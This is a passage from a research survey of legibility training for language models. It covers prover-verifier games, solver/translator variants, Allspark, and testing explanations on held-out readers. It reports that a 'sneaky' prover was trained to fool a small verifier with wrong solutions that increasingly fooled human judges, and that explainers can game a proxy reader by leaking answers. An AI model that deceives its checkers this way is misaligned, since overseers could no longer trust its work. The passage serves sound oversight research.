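3. A fresh verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones, and the prover starts again.

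If a stylistic trick fools the verifier, the sneaky prover will tend to find it, and the next verifier can learn to reject it. To test this, the researchers trained separate provers only to raise the verifier's score, with no reward for being right or wrong. They counted an attack as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. Verifiers built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Those built with a hundredth withstood every attack after the first round, though the attacks were limited to 8,000 training steps.

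The verifier's size also affected training. Verifiers with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and produced weak provers. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and their provers wrote accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed either problem.

This is the only one of these training experiments that tested the result on people. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions grew longer, often solved the problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. With the helpful prover, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well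 as the original model's solutions, and it solved many more problems than the original model.

In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, the contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, so solutions that fooled the small verifier increasingly fooled people too.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training made text easier for humans to evaluate. The experiment supports this for school arithmetic when readers have only 45 seconds. Some of the benefit may come from shorter, tidier solutions, which are easier to judge in that time. The contractors judged solutions rather than learning from them, so the study doesn't show that the training would help people answer questions.

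Training for legibility lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for right answers. They tried to avoid this loss by training one model, the solver, for accuracy and having a second, the translator, rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator keeps the solver's final answer.

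| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-2-7B | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison probably makes the translator look better than it is, because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee say this may have contributed to the prover's low score.

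The rewritten solutions were not tested on people. A faithful translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43 percent of the total here, and those rewrites would help people only if they made the mistakes easier to find.

### Trying the explanations on new readers

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a trained model with readers that were not used in its training. During training, a small model took turns with a frozen copy of itself, each adding a passage to the same reasoning. The frozen copy gave the final answer, and only the first model learned from the result. For the test, the researchers replaced the frozen copy with stronger models.

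With Qwen3-4B as the new partner, maths accuracy fell from 96.9 percent without help to 93.0 with an untrained helper and 89.8 with one trained to solve problems alone. With the Allspark helper it was 96.1 percent, so Allspark's training removed most of the harm. On logic questions, Qwen3-4B scored 81.2 percent without help and 82.8 with the Allspark helper, a difference of two questions out of 128.

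A larger helper, Inkling-Small, gave more help to models from other families. On 96 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, it raised Kimi K2.6's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and Nemotron 3 Ultra's by 17.7 or 5.2, depending on how long Nemotron could think. Here a weaker model helped stronger ones, but the results show that a benefit can carry over to unfamiliar models.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the training, because Liang and colleagues compared these pairs with the stronger model working alone and didn't include an untrained helper. They also prompted the stronger model for an answer when the reasoning reached its limit in the paired procedure, but not when the model worked alone.

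Testing explanations on new readers is simpler. The tester collects explanations from the same explainer before and after training, on questions that neither version trained on, and gives them to several readers. Suppose none of the earlier explanations states its answer, but many of the later ones do. The figures are gains in percentage points.

| Reader | Before training | After training | After training, stated answers removed |
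|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy model used in training | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| Another model from its family | 11 | 28 | 17 |
| Model from a different family | 10 | 26 | 11 |
| People | 8 | 22 | 8 |

Training appears to help every reader in the second column, because any reader can copy a stated answer. With those answers removed, 8 points of improvement remain for the training proxy, 6 for its relative, 1 for the unrelated model and none for the people. Testing with new readers can reveal that an explainer has adapted to one model's habits, but it can reveal leakage only if the tester also removes the answers.

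To show how much of the improvement comes just from answering correctly more often, a second explainer should be trained for the same number of steps, but only to answer correctly. The readers should include strong models, because *Would this change your answer?* found that explanations from trained explainers helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate.

A model is no longer held out once the laboratory uses it to choose among saved versions of the explainer. The laboratory can use one set of readers for these choices and keep another for the final test. Both sets can include people, but not the same people. Kirchner and colleagues tested contractors at several stages of training. This is expensive, but it can show when the proxy model's score keeps rising after the benefit to people has stopped growing.
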